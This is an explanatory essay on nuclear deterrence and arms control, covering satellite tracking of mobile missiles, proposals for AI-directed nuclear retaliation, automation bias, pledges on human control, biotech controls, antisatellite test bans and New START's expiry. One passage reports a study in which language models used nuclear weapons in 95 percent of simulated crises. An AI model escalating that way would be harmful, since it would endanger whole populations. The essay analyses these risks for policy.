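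The Israeli campaign is the more relevant of these cases, but it does not show that anyone could disarm Russia or China. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the war. That may count as success against conventional warheads, but would be a catastrophe if even a few were nuclear. Israeli aircraft could also operate more freely over Iran than American aircraft could expect to over Russia or China. The Ukrainian attacks hit bombers parked at airfields, which suggests that such aircraft are vulnerable but provides little evidence about whether hidden launchers can be found.

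The present evidence favours the sceptics in the argument about dispersed Russian and Chinese launchers. But Chyba argues that even an imperfect and vulnerable surveillance system would probably be destabilising, because the countries being watched would see it as a powerful threat to their second-strike forces. Building the satellites openly for some other purpose would not help much, because Russian and Chinese planners might assume that the United States secretly intended them for a first strike or could quickly adapt them for one. Chyba draws a parallel with the widening of American missile defence policy.

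This is plausible, but Chyba supports this claim about how governments would reason mainly by analogy. Fear might also fade as governments gained experience. Russia and China can buy some commercial images of their own territory to test how well they hide their launchers, although this would not tell them what American military satellites could see.

### Which defences would make things worse?

The effect on stability would depend heavily on how Russia and China responded. Tunnels and better camouflage seem the safest choices, since they make a first strike harder without threatening anyone. Decoys do the same, and Chyba calls them stabilising in themselves, but large numbers of fake launchers would make arms control harder because neither side could confidently count the real ones.

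Chyba is more worried about jamming, blinding or hacking large numbers of satellites, because the risk of misinterpretation is the same as for an attack on early-warning satellites. Feeding false data to an AI system is probably a lesser or greater worry depending on how it is done. Painting a fake launcher on a truck bed in peacetime is ordinary deception, while breaking into an American military network during a crisis could look like preparation for war.

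The worst response Chyba considers is launch on warning. If a country's leaders decided that even their truck-mounted missiles could not survive an attack, they might prepare to fire as soon as they detected one, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Trinkunas and Lin add that governments might plan to strike first or let commanders in the field use nuclear weapons without further orders. Giving commanders that authority would let a country retaliate even if its leaders could not reach them, but it would also increase the number of people who could start a war by mistake.

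A country that keeps its launchers in garrison has to disperse them when a crisis begins, and a rival with good satellites would see them leave. The move might be purely defensive, but the rival would have to decide whether the crews were hiding or getting ready to fire.

### Should a machine order the response?

American planners have also worried about losing time, and in 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, deterrence scholars with the US Air Force, proposed using AI to solve the problem. As Chyba recounts their argument, Russia's Avangard glider and stealthy weapons such as a nuclear underwater drone could leave the United States with too little time to respond. They thought limits on hypersonic weapons would probably prove untenable because several countries would have to be included. The United States might therefore need an AI system, with responses decided in advance, that "detects,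 decides, and directs strategic forces". They noted its resemblance to the "dead hand", the retaliatory system the Soviet Union reportedly built.

A serious argument for automatic retaliation is that it would remove one reason to attack the United States. An attacker might otherwise hope to prevent retaliation by killing the American leadership and cutting its communications before anyone could give an order.

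Chyba accepts that Lowther and McGiffin meant to protect stability, but objects that their proposal would put weapons that could end human civilisation under an AI's control. The system's interactions with new Russian weapons would also probably meet the conditions for a normal accident. Automatic retaliation would help only in the rare case of a real attack on the leadership, while the risk of a false alarm would be present every day.

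The proposal also treats speed as the only solution. The submarines can wait to launch, so the weak point is that nobody with authority may be able to reach them. Chyba and Legvold recommend making early warning, command and control, and communications more resilient, which addresses the same weakness and gives leaders more time instead of taking the decision away from them.

### Would people overrule the machine?

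The problem would remain even if people stayed in charge. Chyba expected AI to push rivals towards decisions at "machine speed", because the slower side would be at a disadvantage. People might remain "in the loop", approving each action, or "on the loop", supervising with the power to step in. Either way, they would depend on AI to process and present more data than they could check. He feared automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output over one's own judgment, especially among people who felt they had no choice but to trust it.

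For example, the tracking system's display might show the position of every Russian launcher during a war. A president's advisers would have only minutes to decide whether a missing launcher was really a decoy, too little time to inspect the underlying images. An error could make a first strike look much safer than it was.

Trinkunas and Lin credit individuals who second-guessed their machines with preventing retaliation during Cold War false alarms, such as the one at Volk airfield. AI might make such doubt harder to act on. There have been few nuclear crises, so developers may have to invent training data with simulations and war games. Users may also get no explanation of how the system reached a conclusion. Drawing on work by Michael Horowitz, Trinkunas and Lin expect users of a new technology to swing between overconfidence and irrational scepticism, so a leader might also dismiss a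 correct warning. They add that good AI could help leaders pick out real signals and avoid misreading an opponent. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, is therefore a reason to test these systems and limit their use, but it doesn't justify banning them from all warning and intelligence work.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has distracted people from more realistic threats. It reports a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated international crises. The simulations are poor evidence of what a government would do, since a model in a game has no country to lose and no officials to restrain it. The results matter more if officials ask similar models to draft options for a real crisis.

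In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that leaders with little time could receive a menu of nuclear and conventional responses devised by algorithms. Kimball also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse vast streams of data.

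Chyba and Legvold, the volume's editors, had accepted in 2020 that AI would do more of this analysis, but they recommended that it not be allowed, intentionally or inadvertently, to "enter or creep into" decisions on nuclear use. The recommendation came from one or a few contributors and the editors endorsed it, but they did not list it among the points of broad agreement. Creep is hard to prevent. A government can refuse to build a dead hand, but it is much less clear when an AI's summary of intelligence or ranked list of options has begun to determine the decision.

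### What have governments promised?

Governments have since made several statements and commitments on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that the two presidents were addressing the danger most people think of first, that leaders might leave the decision to a machine. Congress also made it US policy in 2024 that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions. In May 2026 Russia said that human judgment played a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

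The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept a common rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

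The vote shows that these governments would not support a UN demand that covered the whole command system and came with a call to explain their safeguards in public. It does not mean that they want AI to launch their weapons, since five of them had promised or would soon promise to keep people in control.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but does not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government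 has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

These promises would rule out the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, if governments kept them, but they do much less about automation bias. The 2024 US-China statement concerns the decision itself, so a president could comply with it while acting on a false warning from an AI system. The promise by the United States, Britain and France also covers the information that leaders receive, but "human involvement" could mean anything from a careful independent check to a glance at a screen. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complains that governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account.

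He wants nuclear powers to keep AI that supports early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent a faulty program from firing a missile, though its output could still lead a frightened leader to fire one.

The promises also don't cover Chyba's surveillance case. A government could keep a person in charge of every nuclear decision and still build satellites and software to find its rival's missile trucks.

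## What can arms control still do about new technologies?

Inspectors have no good way to count the software that finds missile trucks, though they can count the trucks themselves. Chyba had met this difficulty in biotechnology long before he wrote about AI. In *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, Chyba and Greninger (2004) argued that neither Cold War arms control nor the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons offered a good model for controlling biotechnology.

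### Two mismatches

In *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* (2006), Chyba describes two mismatches between biotechnology and the usual tools of arms control. One is that biotechnology advances faster than diplomacy. Between 1990 and 2000, DNA synthesis (building DNA from chemicals) became more than 500 times faster. Diplomats spent most of that decade negotiating how to check compliance with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and never reached agreement.

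The other mismatch is scale, since inspection suits large plants. Unless it steals the material, a government that wants a nuclear bomb needs such plants to enrich uranium or to produce and separate plutonium. Chyba and Greninger thought that even the gas centrifuge, the enrichment technology most likely to spread, was beyond non-state groups. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there were still only eight or nine in 2004.

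Biology has much weaker bottlenecks. A small laboratory can do consequential work, hospitals and companies want the same equipment, and automation keeps reducing the hands-on skill that users need. Chyba still thought inspections could be useful at large production plants, where a government might run a secret weapons programme, but he did not expect them to work against genetic engineering in small laboratories.

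He also warned against dramatising the danger. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some scientific training, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 and failed. Five people died in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, while infectious diseases killed about 14 million a year. Controls that slowed medical research could therefore cause more deaths than they prevented, mostly in poor countries.

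### A web of partial measures

Since no single control would be enough, Chyba and Greninger proposed a combination that included export controls, better security for stocks of dangerous pathogens, oversight of the riskiest research and encouragement for scientists to report illicit work. They used the term "silver bullet fallacy" for rejecting a measure because it would not solve the whole problem. Oversight of research, for example, would miss a terrorist group working in secret. But most such groups would try to copy published science instead of doing original research, so overseeing legitimate scientists could still reduce the risk.

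Chyba and Greninger took a second warning from the physicist Herbert York, the "fallacy of the last move", which is the mistake of assuming that an adversary will not find a way around a new defence. The United States was then stockpiling 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, while published animal research suggested that an altered virus might defeat a vaccine. They still wanted the vaccine because it would protect people against the known disease, but they expected a long race between defences and ways around them.

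Disease surveillance holds up well against both warnings because it doesn't depend on guessing which disease will come next. In 2003 health workers contained SARS, a new disease with no vaccine or cure, through contact tracing and quarantine. Chyba and Greninger cautioned that these measures might not work against a disease as infectious as influenza. Travellers can also cross the world before they have symptoms, so a country that watches only its own hospitals will detect an outbreak late. Chyba criticised Congress for repeatedly failing to pass a bill whose 2006 version would have spent $35 million on surveillance in developing countries.

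Some biological defence research can be misread, as in Chyba's nuclear examples. If a government secretly engineers pathogens to test its protection against them, and the news leaks, other governments may conclude that it is building weapons. Chyba and Greninger wanted a list of experiments that American agencies could do only with White House approval and congressional oversight.

In biotechnology, the closest equivalent to the nuclear bottleneck is the supply of made-to-order DNA. In May 2006 scientists at a meeting in Berkeley called for every DNA synthesis company to check its customers and screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Most companies did not do so systematically, and the available software missed novel hazards and raised many false alarms. The Harvard biologist George Church had suggested going further by licensing new synthesis machines, fitting them with electronic locators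 and programming them to block dangerous orders. Only a few companies made the machines, so Chyba thought pressure from governments and civil society might establish such standards without a treaty.

Screening has since spread, but much of it remains voluntary. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to check both orders and customers. In 2024 the White House published rules that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within ninety days, but the deadline passed without one. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. At the start of 2026, no American law required every supplier to screen.

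### Which new technologies could a treaty limit?

In his 2020 essay, Chyba extended the argument from biotechnology to enabling technologies in general, including AI. His standard is effective verification, which the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze described in 1989. Under this standard, monitors must be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. It is hard to see how they could do this for a program that analyses satellite images, because its owner can copy it to another computer in minutes.

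The largest AI models may be a partial exception, though this was harder to see in 2020. Training them takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. In this respect, training resembles uranium enrichment more than work in a small biology laboratory. But anyone who has a finished model can copy it, and a program that looks for missile trucks need not be especially large. A government that counts its rival's chips might learn how much computing power the rival has, but much less about how the rival uses it.

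Chyba thought formal limits were technically possible for things that rivals can see, such as some classes of hypersonic vehicle. New START already covered one hypersonic glider, Russia's Avangard, because Russia mounts it on a type of long-range ballistic missile that the treaty limited. Russia showed the weapon to American inspectors in 2019. Limits on shorter-range gliders would be harder to negotiate because, as Chyba acknowledged, countries want conventional versions and an agreement would probably have to include more than two parties.

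Satellites are even easier to monitor because tracking stations can check their numbers and orbits. Governments could agree to limit the size and capability of constellations so that they don't endanger road-mobile missiles. A cap on total numbers would also reduce the risk of collisions. An American president would have to persuade Congress to give up some hope of destroying enemy missiles before launch. Chyba acknowledged the obvious political arguments against this but wanted people to engage with them.

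The cap also has a practical problem. Companies have launched thousands of communications satellites since 2019, and a limit on all satellites low enough to protect missile trucks would probably rule out much of that industry. A limit on imaging satellites alone would spare it, but monitors would have to know what each satellite carries, and a satellite's orbit does not fully reveal its purpose.

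### A limited ban on antisatellite tests

Chyba had already helped to design one agreement around what monitors can see. *A Verifiable Limited Test Ban for Anti-satellite Weapons* (Liemer and Chyba 2010) responded to the destruction of two satellites. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at an altitude of 864 kilometres, leaving more than 2,300 pieces large enough to track, some of which will stay in orbit for centuries. A year later the United States shot down a failing satellite at 247 kilometres, where the upper atmosphere drags debris down much faster. NASA expected 99 percent of the debris to fall within a week.

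A ban on antisatellite weapons would be very hard to define. Any satellite that can manoeuvre could ram another, and a government might turn a missile defence interceptor into an antisatellite weapon by changing only its software. Liemer and Chyba therefore proposed banning an effect instead, with countries agreeing not to deliberately destroy or damage any spacecraft above a fixed altitude in low Earth orbit in a way that creates debris.

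They suggested a ceiling of 250 to 300 kilometres. American missile defence tests took place at about 230 kilometres, so the ban would not stop them. The International Space Station orbited at around 350. Small debris takes about a month to fall from 300 kilometres and about a year from 400.

The United States could verify the ban with the sensors it already used to track launches, satellites and debris. A violator might claim that a collision was an accident, but Liemer and Chyba thought the launch site, the identity of the satellite and the political situation would usually show whether this was true. The claim that a harmless fly-by had gone wrong would also be unconvincing, because navigation errors are far more likely to cause a miss than a hit.

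Under the proposal, countries could still develop and stockpile antisatellite weapons, put them in orbit, fly past other satellites and use weapons that leave no debris. They could also test below the ceiling, and those tests would help them prepare for attacks higher up. A satellite at 300 kilometres moves at about 7.7 kilometres per second and one at 864 kilometres at about 7.4, so a country that can hit the lower one mainly needs a rocket that can reach the higher one. The ban would therefore protect orbits from peacetime tests but do little to prevent the wartime attack on early-warning satellites that Chyba later feared.

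Some debris would still rise above the altitude limit. Two days after the American shootdown at 247 kilometres, half of the debris was on orbits that rose above 600 kilometres. Liemer and Chyba suggested that an agreement might also call for countries to minimise debris that rises far above the limit.

In a later test, in 2019, India destroyed a satellite at about 300 kilometres, close to the proposed ceiling. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one at about 480 kilometres, clearly above the ceiling. The Russian test left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and forced the space station's crew to take shelter.

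In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of antisatellite missiles launched from the Earth. The pledge has no altitude ceiling, so it restricts missile tests more than Liemer and Chyba's 2010 proposal would. But it doesn't cover weapons in orbit, which their ban would cover if they created debris. That December the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained.

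Liemer and Chyba had rejected a complete test ban because it would preserve the advantage of China, Russia and the United States, so newer space powers might not accept it. Most countries without these weapons supported the resolution, which suggests that Liemer and Chyba were too pessimistic about them. Russia and China opposed it even though they had already tested the weapons.

If the aim is to prevent debris, the American pledge does some good even though the United States had little reason to hold another test, and everyone with a tracking radar can see whether the United States keeps its promise. Critics call the pledge empty because the United States had already shown that it could hit a satellite and kept its interceptors. Russia and China complained that the resolution would not stop anyone from building or using the weapons. These objections fairly describe the pledge's military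 effect.

### The seven recommendations

The *Dædalus* volume ends with seven recommendations. Chyba and Legvold report broad but not universal agreement among its authors on the first four:

1. The United States and Russia should extend New START from 2021 to 2026 and use the time to negotiate a successor.
2. If treaties prove impossible, the two countries should make politically binding agreements, which are not legal treaties and need no ratification, to keep as many of the benefits as they can.
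3. The United States, Russia and China should discuss their strategic concerns and explain which actions by a rival they would find most dangerous.
4. The three should look for common ground on restraining arms races and destabilising technologies, then make politically binding agreements about them.

The other three came from one or a few authors, and the editors endorsed them:

5. The United States should make its systems more resilient, especially early warning and command and control, so that a conventional, cyber or biological attack is less likely to escalate.
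6. Governments should keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
7. Supporters of deterrence and supporters of disarmament should stop treating their aims as opposed, since limits on weapons and better communication can serve both.

### What happened to New START?

Most of the volume's authors feared that the treaty would not be extended, but Presidents Biden and Putin extended it in February 2021, days before it was due to expire. The authors also doubted that a successor would follow. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

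Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. President Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

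Those six months produced no agreement. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva said Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. This is Russia's account, but it matches the fear that losing the treaty would encourage each side to prepare for the worst. In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

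Talks with China have been just as fragile. The United States and China discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In autumn 2026, US officials said they had been talking quietly with China about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France also met in New York that October, but none of the five governments has publicly described the results.

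On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which is close to the editors' third recommendation. They set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also gave no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Xi did not repeat in his statement China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, and this omission may matter more than the declaration. But China may not have dropped the demand. Trump told Fox News that morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its buildup.

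### Are political promises worth having?

Chyba and Legvold argue that governments should vigorously explore politically binding agreements, which do not need ratification, because the US Senate seems unwilling to ratify treaties of almost any kind. They concede that a new president could repudiate such an agreement more readily than a treaty and that verification would be weaker. They also question how realistic these agreements are, because Russia wants any new deal to address missile defence, precision conventional weapons and the arsenals of other countries.

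Making an agreement legally binding also does less to secure compliance than the objection implies. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia stopped carrying out the New START treaty three years before it expired. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev promised, without a treaty, to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Both sides made large withdrawals, but they had not agreed to any inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

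The editors' argument fits less well with Washington's refusal of Putin's offer to keep to the New START limits. The offer needed no Senate vote, so ratification cannot be the only obstacle. It would have left each side relying mainly on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. Each can count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, and both can add warheads to missiles they already have.

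Whether a commitment can be verified therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a treaty. A promise not to blow up satellites can work fairly well because violations are easy to see. A promise about AI or cyber weapons reassures a rival much less. For these technologies, Chyba mainly recommends talks in which each side explains what it might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. Such talks need no inspectors, and the dialogue announced in Shenzhen could include them even if the three governments never agree on a limit.
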